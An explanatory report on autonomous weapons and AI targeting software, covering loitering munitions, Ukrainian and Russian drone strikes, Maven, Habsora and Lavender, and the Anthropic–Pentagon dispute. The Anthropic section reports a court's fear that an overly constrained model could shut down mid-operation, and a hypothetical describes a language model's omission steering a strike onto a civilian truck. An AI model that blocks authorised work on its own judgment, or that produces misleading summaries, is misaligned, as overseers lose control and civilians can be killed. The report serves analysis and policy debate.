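The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, has more advanced recognition software than the Harpy needs. Its automatic target recognition learns the appearance of a target type before the strike and compares it with the bomb's camera images on the approach. In standard use, the pilot selects the target type and assigns a particular target to each bomb, so despite its more advanced software, the SPICE-250 is an example of execution autonomy rather than decision autonomy.

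That could change without a new sensor or a new bomb. Under Rafael's approach, each customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target. Rafael has also described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade. Sari considers a broader use, in which a weapon like the SPICE-250 searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns in unknown positions. It would classify what it found, rank the matches, divide its attack among them and track each one until impact. It could fail in more ways than the Harpy, because its choices would depend on learned proxy features and time would pass between detecting an object and hitting it.

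| Weapon | What people settle | What the machine settles |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | When the gun is active, and whether to stop it | Which incoming threat to fire at, and when |
| Harpy | Search area and library of hostile radars | Which radar to attack, where and when |
| SPICE-250, standard use | Target type and the particular target for each bomb | How to find that target and home on it |
| SPICE-250, Sari's search example | Categories, profiles, threshold, ranking criteria and area | Which objects to attack, and how to divide the attack among them |

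### Why the surroundings matter as much as the detector

In an invented example, a weapon searches a district that contains 5 rocket launchers and 1,000 other vehicles. Its detector finds 95% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for launchers. On average, it will identify 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 launchers correctly and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 other vehicles wrongly, so only about a third of its identifications are right.

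The detector in this example classifies about 99% of all the vehicles correctly, but a weapon that attacked the first match it found would still hit the wrong vehicle about two times in three. This is because the other vehicles outnumber the launchers by 200 to 1, so misidentifying a small share of them produces more matches than correctly identifying most of the launchers.

If the detector finds a share *d* of *L* launchers and wrongly matches a share *f* of *N* other vehicles, the share of correct matches is *dL* / (*dL* + *fN*). The table applies this formula to a few variations.

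| Launchers | Other vehicles | False-match rate | True matches | False matches | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1% | 4.75 | 10 | 32% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.75 | 1 | 83% |
| 5 | 100 | 1% | 4.75 | 1 | 83% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.95 | 10 | 9% |

Cutting the false-match rate to a tenth raises the share of correct matches from about 33% to about 83%. Using the original detector where there is a tenth of the traffic has the same effect, because the formula contains the false-match rate and the number of other vehicles only as a product. An operator who cannot improve the software can therefore reduce errors by choosing a quieter place or hour. Good test results from an empty training range are weak evidence of how the weapon will perform beside a motorway.

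The last row shows that matches become less reliable as an attack succeeds. Once other weapons have destroyed four of the five launchers, only 9% of the same detector's matches in the same district are correct. If the fifth launcher drives away, every match is false. The software has not changed, and the weapon cannot detect that no launchers remain.

A long search can have a similar effect. If traffic keeps moving through the district and the weapon examines 3,000 other vehicles over an afternoon instead of 1,000, the expected number of false matches rises to 30 and the share of all matches that are correct falls to about 14%.

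Raising the match threshold reduces false matches, but the detector also misses more launchers. Suppose a stricter setting brings false matches down to 0.1% but the detector then finds only 60% of the launchers. It would match 3 of the 5 launchers and 1 other vehicle, so 75% of its matches would be right. Article 36 likewise notes that a narrow profile risks missing intended targets, while a crude one needs tighter control over where people use it. Its example is a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. Such a weapon might be acceptable against an isolated armoured column, but it could cause serious civilian harm where military and civilian vehicles share the roads.

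The real situation is probably worse than calculated, because the formula treats the false-match rate as a fixed property of the detector. If the software mistakes one lorry carrying drainpipes for a launcher, it will probably mistake the next one too, and a district with a builders' merchant will have many such lorries. An enemy can also create false matches on purpose. The ICRC warns that hacking, spoofing, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make these systems less reliable in war than in peacetime.

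### How armed forces mostly use these weapons

Armed forces currently avoid much of this problem by keeping look-alikes out of the weapon's reach. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. They use most of these weapons where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and a person who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception, as armed forces have used them with far fewer restrictions. The resulting harm to civilians led states to ban or restrict mines by treaty.

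Some of these limits are now loosening. The ICRC reports military interest in a wider range of targets and situations, and in offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, which search for targets instead of waiting for them. It also points to AI in targeting and to swarms, groups of weapons that coordinate with one another. False matches can do more harm with a swarm. In the invented district, a single weapon that explodes on impact can hit at most one of the ten wrongly matched vehicles, but a swarm of fifteen could hit them all.

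The limit on targets is probably the most important of these, because the other limits partly depend on it. Radars and warships have distinctive signatures and are often far from civilian traffic, while military trucks share roads with civilian trucks that can look similar. Someone who wants a weapon to find trucks will also want it to work near roads, beyond radio range, and long enough for a truck to appear.

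### Kargu-2 and V2U

Weapons that go beyond the usual limits have been in the news since 2021, but in most cases the evidence does not show that a machine picked the target. According to Just Security, a 2021 United Nations report described how Libyan government forces had used the Kargu-2, a drone made by the Turkish company STM, to find and attack supply convoys and retreating fighters during the country's second civil war. The drones had no data connection to their operators, and some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous.

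STM disputes this and states that a human operator is meant to carry out the whole of a Kargu-2 precision strike. Neither side's evidence settles whether a drone selected its own targets in Libya. Without a data connection, nobody could intervene at that stage, but an operator could have locked the drone on to a vehicle beforehand, as happens with terminal guidance in Ukraine. STM's statement describes how it intends people to use the drone, but Libyan forces may have used it differently, and the company has a commercial reason to play down the report.

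Evidence about Russia's V2U, a loitering munition, comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which described it as autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025. Just Security reports that its sensors and software let it operate where jamming blocks radio control, and that it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence has better access to Russian weapons than most outsiders, but it also serves one side in the war. Even if the V2U can select targets itself, Russia may also use it against targets that people have chosen.

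### The "Terminator mode" test

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* about a 2024 battlefield test. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator mode" that gave them full control over whom and what to attack. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

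If the account is accurate, these drones had far more decision autonomy than a Harpy. Their profile seems to have included almost any person or vehicle in the area, so other people's safety depended almost entirely on the choice of area.

The test probably took place, but the evidence that the drones killed soldiers is weak. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the drones had no video feed or other link, so nobody watched the attacks. Human-piloted drones flew over afterwards, and their crews concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". On an active front, other weapons could have caused some or all of that damage. The only named witness makes such drones and was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. However, he described a single trial that his company has not repeated, which makes it seem less likely that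 he was advertising a product.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The best-documented case so far is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a small Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station. Kramer's report for *The New York Times*, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes what Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded from the wreckage of this and other drones. People had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and, once close, to choose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

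Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside the drones, and Ukrainian officials said that the computer from the strike was unencrypted. It held images of the terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

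The missing antenna and the terrain images are weak evidence that the drone selected its own target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates might also have no antenna and use terrain images to navigate. The minicomputer is also weak evidence by itself, since it can run many kinds of software. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile. The code is the strongest evidence of target selection, but the public account of it comes from the Ukrainian side. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they contained its product, but Meduza notes that the published article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Together, the findings make it likely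 that Russia is testing drones that select targets. It is somewhat less certain that this drone was one of them.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. But the system's choice of target may not have caused them. The drone failed to get around a building, hit a wall and exploded before it reached the petrol station. A drone flying to a coordinate could have crashed the same way. The strike is therefore evidence that such drones are dangerous in a city, but it doesn't show how often they match the wrong object.

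The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, also overstates the machine's role. People chose the petrol station and left the drone to pick an object within it. The drone had decision autonomy over a few dozen metres, much less than the Harpy has, and the decision that put civilians in danger was mostly a human one. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at pumps and tanks at petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres.

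In other respects, the strike departs from nearly every limit the ICRC describes. The drone was mobile, it flew over a city, its target was a civilian object, and it had no antenna, so nobody could supervise it. Ukrainian officials date the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia to May 2026. Until then, according to Meduza, both armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen.

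Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were running similar tests in Crimea with systems that select targets independently. Meduza found no reports of deaths from these systems. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* reports that Ukrainian military officials maintain that people still make the decisions to use lethal force. The officials' claim can hold as a general rule if such tests remain rare, but a drone that carries a live warhead and selects its own target is an exception to that rule even if it kills nobody.

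## Who decides when software recommends the target?

Officials who promise that people still make the decision to use lethal force can keep that promise in case C, because no missile is fired until an officer approves the launcher that the software recommends as a target. Formally, then, the machine has no decision autonomy. But the officer's role can range from investigating the target afresh to approving it with a single click.

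### From raw data to a recommendation

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on decision trees, which are chains of if-then rules. Many newer systems learn patterns from data instead. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) separates descriptive uses, which organise data, from predictive uses and from prescriptive ones, which recommend an action. Software that helps to target a launcher can combine all three.

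MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Image-recognition models look for vehicles and changes in the terrain, while language software searches text for people, places and intentions. Users can set alerts and ask the system questions in plain English. Much of this description comes from Palantir itself, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists tend to repeat the company's marketing.

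Software can then help compile the file on the target. It can link a truck seen today to a sighting last week and to an intercepted call, and a language model can draft the summary. If the target is a person, the software may make the link by matching faces. Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine, says it holds 2 billion images from Russian social media, but Wood and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable its matching is.

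The software can then rank the truck against other possible targets and suggest how to attack it. People still make most of the judgments about whether the intelligence is credible. If the officer approves, the order goes to a crew, which carries it out as in case A.

Real screens differ and armed forces keep many details secret, so the following table describes an invented one.

| What the officer sees | What the officer may not see |
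|---|---|
| An image with a box around the truck, labelled "launcher" | The vehicles that the software dismissed |
| A confidence score of 0.93 | How often the software is wrong in a district like this one |
| "Two sources agree" | Whether both sources go back to the same report |
| A short written summary | What the summary leaves out |
| A rank of third out of fourteen | What the ranking rewards |

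The line about two sources can mislead badly because the screen looks the same whether or not the sources are independent. Suppose that, as in the invented district in the previous section, there is one launcher for every 200 other vehicles, and that each source is 20 times more likely to flag a launcher than another vehicle. If the sources are independent, two flags raise the odds that the truck is a launcher from 1:200 to 400:200, a probability of 67%. If the second source repeats the first, the odds rise only to 20:200, or 9%.

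An officer who catches such errors can greatly increase the share of attacks that are on real launchers. The detector in that district produced an average of 4.75 correct matches and 10 false ones. If the officer approves every match, 32% of the attacks are on launchers. If the officer approves all the real launchers and rejects half the false matches, the share rises to 49%, and if the officer rejects nine in ten, it rises to 83%. Cutting the detector's false-match rate to a tenth of its current level would produce the same increase. To reject nine in ten false matches, the officer needs time, some information that the software did not supply, and resistance to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

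### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven, the Pentagon's computer-vision programme, began in 2017 and led to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the platform a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Using one system is convenient, but an officer who doubts a recommendation may now have fewer separate systems to check it against.

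Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a 2024 report for Bloomberg, gave one of the few public figures for review time. It described a user who could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Manson also reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and less than 30% of the time in snow. The software has probably improved a good deal since then. After a user signs off on a target in Maven, a commander still has to approve the strike.

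Faster review could spare civilians, for example if staff used the time saved to study who lives near a target. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, found no evidence that AI reduced harm in Maven's early use in Somalia. Civilian harm increased when the US military introduced the system. This does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change over the same period.

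### Habsora and Lavender

Israel's Habsora, or "the Gospel", recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the system had produced 100 targets a day during the May 2021 war in Gaza, and that Israel attacked half of them. Staff had previously produced about 50 a year. In November 2023 the IDF said its targeting division had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza since the war began in October, though it did not attribute all of them to Habsora.

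No firm figure exists for how long people spent reviewing each of Habsora's recommendations. An intelligence source told the Israeli magazine +972 that a person looked at every target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. The IDF, quoted in the Guardian's *‘The Gospel’* (2023), described the goal as a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A match is good evidence if the person examined the intelligence without knowing the machine's conclusion, but it may only show that the person went along with the machine if they saw its recommendation first.

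Lavender marks people as targets rather than buildings. Nearly everything publicly known about its use comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told Abraham that the system rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

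According to the officers, the check often consisted of confirming that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This could catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. The officers also said that a manual check of several hundred cases had found the system right about 90% of the time. If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, although Israel did not necessarily attack all of them.

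The IDF rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian and denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

The officers' accounts agree on many details, but outsiders cannot check them against the IDF's records. The IDF's denial is consistent with part of their account, because a database that cross-references intelligence can also score people. The two sides conflict mainly over what staff did with the output. The IDF's rule may have required an independent examination while commanders under pressure accepted checks of 20 seconds. If the officers are right, a person approved each strike, but the software had in effect made the decision for most of those targets.

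### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor's (2026) analysis for Newsweek, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. AI played some part. The US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and maintained that humans make the final calls, according to the headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

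How large a part Maven played is less certain. Newsweek reports that forces struck the first 1,000 targets with Maven's help, and the Washington Post, as quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), gave AI partial credit for the pace. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary goes further and says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. The origin of that number is unclear, because the commentary cites a Reuters report dated 20 March, about a week before Newsweek's count reached 13,000. "Supported" is also vague, since it could describe a strike on a launcher that Maven discovered or one on an airfield that analysts had known about for decades and only looked up in Maven.

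The pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but several officers can work at once, and staff had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. The time officers spent reviewing targets that the software found after the fighting started would be better evidence, but no public figure has emerged.

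The most serious allegation concerns a deadly strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This may be a fair warning about such systems in general, but it does not establish that software recommended the school. A person working from an old map could make the same mistake.

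Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as their programmers intended and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that forces use such software mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as they can, and that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory. On this view, the software can influence a war even if every recommendation is accurate, because a long list of valid targets makes it easy to keep striking without asking what the strikes achieve.

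### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The day before the war began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The dispute between the government and the company was partly about fully autonomous weapons. The fullest public account of how it started is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out uncontested facts.

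US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or might use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Trump announced the government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline.

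Anthropic objected to using today's AI models to power autonomous weapons, but not to such weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, but that today's models are not reliable enough to power them and would put troops and civilians at risk. He offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability.

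Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the department. The two sides therefore disagreed less about autonomous weapons than about whether a supplier may limit how the armed forces use its product. Both sides' concerns are understandable, since a commander needs to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation, and a manufacturer may know better than its customer where a model fails.

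Courts have since split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She found it undisputed that the company has no backdoor access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block authorised uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also took seriously the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

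By then the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The case was still open that month.

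Throughout the dispute, Anthropic's restriction covered only some of the ways a model can contribute to an attack. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. That definition covers the weapon in case B but not the software in case C. He said in the same statement that US defence and security agencies were already using Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning.

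Suppose a language model summarises reports on forty vehicles and ranks one truck as the top target. According to one report, the truck delivers pipes to a builders' merchant, but the summary omits this. An officer reads the summary and approves the strike. The model had no authority to attack anything, but its omission determined which truck the missile hit.

Whether Claude influenced any particular strike in this way is unknown. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that US forces relied heavily on Claude, mainly through Maven, for targeting in Iran, and credits it with making the first day's 1,000 strikes possible. Other accounts of that day give only partial credit, and they give it to Maven or AI in general. Anthropic itself might not know whether Claude influenced a strike. According to the court order, the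 restriction was purely contractual, and the company could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitoring software could not intervene.

Anthropic's argument about reliability also applies to recommendations, though less strongly. A model too unreliable to choose a target alone will sometimes recommend the wrong one. Anthropic would presumably answer that trained personnel exercise "critical judgment", which, according to Amodei's statement, fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to do. That is a good answer if the officer has the time and information to find the missing report, but not if the officer reads only the summary.

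### Should the rules for weapons apply to targeting software?

The argument for treating such software like an autonomous weapon is that in both case B and case C, a machine works out that a vehicle is a launcher. Bode argues that merely placing a person at the end of the process gives only the appearance of meaningful human control, because doing so ignores how working with a machine shapes that person's behaviour.

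A rule that covered only weapons that select and engage targets by themselves would also be easy to avoid. A manufacturer could add a screen and a button to the weapon in case B and have an operator press the button for every match. Each attack would then need human approval, but the weapon would hit the same vehicles as before. Errors can also spread further through recommendation software, because one flawed model may supply targets to every unit that uses it.

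The main reply is that a person still decides whether to use force after the software produces its output. Sari treats this as a legal difference, because an autonomous weapon engages targets with force and so falls under the law on weapons, while decision support only informs people who may use force. The officer can wait, ask for another drone pass or refuse, and the law already governs the officer's order. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* also lists the two kinds of system separately, but it counts both as significant risks and warns that people may rely too much on the software's output.

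Another objection is that the term "decision support" covers too many different systems. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one military AI system often do not apply to another, and that people debating these systems should name the particular system and its use. Rules written for weapons would make little sense for a program that drafts routine briefings, even if the briefings sometimes mention targets.

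The reply is convincing about classification, since software that sends a name to an officer is not a weapon and calling it one would blur a useful legal category. It is a much less convincing reason to leave the software without specific rules, because it assumes that the officer's decision affects what gets attacked. An armed force could test this by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many the officers reject. If they reject nine in ten, the human decision is a real safeguard. If they reject almost none, case C differs from case B only by a short delay, and limits on target types and places of use make as much sense for the software as for the weapon. Such rules could apply only to software that recommends particular people or objects for attack, which would exempt the briefing program.

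Bode would probably find even this too narrow, because focusing on the final approval draws attention away from earlier stages such as preparing the data. Whoever labels the training images decides what counts as a launcher long before an officer sees the truck. If those images include no trucks carrying pipes, the software may mistake such trucks for launchers in every district, and each officer will see only one of these mistakes.

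## Where do official definitions draw the line?

The software in case C falls outside most official definitions of an autonomous weapon, because governments wrote those definitions to cover weapons, not the information that reaches an officer. For weapons, the definitions broadly follow the division between choosing a target and carrying out the attack. They differ on how precisely a person must choose the target, and on whether a weapon's category depends on what it can do or on what its users intend.

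### The three US categories

The United States sets its policy in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines three categories. As in most definitions, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself after activation. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

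A semi-autonomous weapon may automate almost everything except the choice of target. It may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in. The missile in case A is therefore semi-autonomous, however capable its seeker. The weapon in case B is autonomous because "launchers" is a class of target, and choosing a class does not count as selecting a target under the directive. A video link and an abort button would make that weapon operator-supervised but still autonomous.

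In case C the missile is semi-autonomous, and the recommendation software falls outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. If a manufacturer built the same software into a weapon, the weapon would be semi-autonomous as long as the operator kept control over the decision to select each target. The category does not depend on how carefully the operator checks. An officer who approves a launcher after 20 seconds has selected it just as much as one who studied it for an hour. The directive addresses the quality of the decision separately, by requiring trained operators and displays that they can readily understand.

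### Senior approval and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Among other things, they verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that the weapon's targeting logic accounts for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change enough to take it outside the original approval.

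Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review unless they also have an autonomous mode. The exemption also covers operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only objects as targets. The Phalanx gun qualifies when it shoots at incoming missiles. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles, and another covers weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. The directive does not cover mines, although the Red Cross counts them as autonomous weapons.

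These exemptions give developers a reason to prefer the semi-autonomous label, since it spares them two rounds of senior approval. The directive limits this incentive by requiring acquisition staff to document why a weapon is exempt. It also requires commanders to get the senior approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to Just Security, the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That goes further than the text, which sets out how such a weapon could be approved. Just Security also notes that the Pentagon has never directly stated that it deploys no such weapons.

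The directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level changes with the weapon's environment. This is reasonable, because a ship's crew under missile attack cannot examine each missile, while a staff planning a strike on a parked launcher can take hours. But the directive gives no method for determining the appropriate level in either case, so outsiders have little basis for judging a particular approval.

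### What happens when communications fail

The 2012 directive required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not select and engage new targets by itself if its communications link degraded or failed. The weapon could still attack a target that an authorised person had already selected.

The 2023 text has no separate rule of this kind. It requires measures that give sufficient confidence that every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator, so without a link to the operator it would have to end the engagement.

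The change makes little difference for a drone that has already locked on to a launcher, because either version lets it continue after jamming cuts the signal. If the launcher disappears, the 2023 text does not let a semi-autonomous drone hunt for a replacement. A drone designed to do that would be an autonomous weapon and would usually need senior approval. However, the 2023 text no longer includes an explicit instruction to engineers about losing the link, which is a common failure. The general rule also depends on limits that people set beforehand. If the operator allowed the weapon to operate for an hour across a whole valley, losing the link after five minutes does not by itself require it to stop.

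The directive separately requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by jamming and degraded communications. However, it defines "minimise" fairly permissively, as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, rather than achieving the lowest possible risk.

### Why lock-on after launch counts as semi-autonomous

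A missile that locks on after launch may be out of its operator's sight when its seeker first detects the target. It then has to detect something by itself, much as the weapon in case B does. The directive still classes it as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's acquisition basket (the area it covers when it switches on) are those the operator selected.

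Crews can make it much less likely that the basket contains other vehicles. They can fire soon after someone sights the launcher, wait until it is away from traffic, or switch the seeker on late, when it covers less ground. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a weapon that loses its target behind trees, that the district averages two other vehicles per square kilometre that the software cannot tell from the launcher. The chance that the basket contains none of them is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, if it covers 0.05 square kilometres, and e^(−2), or about 14%, if it covers one square kilometre.

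The directive sets no minimum for this probability, so a crew could follow the best available procedure, fire with a 14% chance of a clear basket and still appear to satisfy the wording. Whether a missile of this kind carries out a person's choice of target or selects one itself depends on where and when the crew fires it. An official who classifies the missile years before anyone uses it has to assume that crews will follow the procedures.

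History also helps explain the rule. The Washington defence think tank CNAS (2021) describes eight decades of US weapons with autonomous functions and the spread of fire-and-forget weapons after the Second World War. A definition that counted every seeker that finds its target in flight as autonomous would have put long-established missiles in the same category as a drone that searches a district for trucks.

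### The specific target group

The directive lets the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select either an individual target or a "specific target group", meaning a discrete group such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A class of target or a model of tank does not qualify as a specific target group.

CNAS describes a weapon whose classification depends on this provision. A guided carrier flies to a concentration of targets that a person has selected and releases guided submunitions above it. Each submunition then selects and engages one target in the group without human intervention. If the group is a formation of ten tanks, a person decides to attack the formation and the submunitions decide which tanks to hit. US policy still classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, although the submunitions have decision autonomy within the group.

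Drawing the line here is defensible if the group is compact and contains only tanks. The operator has then seen everything the weapon could hit, and it may not matter much whether a submunition strikes the third tank or the seventh. The argument weakens when the group spreads out or mixes with other vehicles, because the weapon may then select among objects the operator never saw.

The provision is hard to apply to an example from Just Security, in which a drone swarm is sent to attack a formation of ten tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. If the operator selected the ten individual tanks, each remains selected wherever it goes. If the operator selected the formation, there is no longer a discrete group to attack. The directive does not settle which of these the operator selected.

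The first reading works only if the drones can tell those ten tanks from others. Suppose the search area contains thirty more tanks of the same model. If the drones cannot distinguish them, a tank they attack at random has a 25% chance of being one of the ten. In practice they are attacking any tank of that model in the area, and the directive expressly excludes a model of tank as a specific target group. Nobody selected the other thirty tanks, although all forty may be lawful targets.

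A swarm that has tracked every tank since the sighting is in a much stronger position, because the operator's choice still determines which vehicles it can hit. If tracking is interrupted, the better reading of the present text is that the swarm should stop or ask the operator to select again, because a weapon must end an engagement that it cannot complete as its commander and operator intended. Just Security reaches no firm conclusion, but says that continuing the hunt would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

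### Classifying weapons by task

The US categories depend on a weapon's task rather than its sophistication. CNAS (2015), a think tank not speaking for the government, explained the reasoning. An autonomous weapon differs from a homing missile because a machine, not a person, now decides that "this particular target will be engaged with force". This approach has aged well because recognition software has improved enormously since 2015, and a definition based on intelligence would have needed constant revision.

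It is less clear whether the task in question is one the weapon can perform or one its users assign to it. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to do. Just Security points out that some weapons could already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Anduril's Altius drone, which reportedly waits for an operator's decision before attacking, may be an example. An armed force could remove such a restriction much faster than it could build a new weapon.

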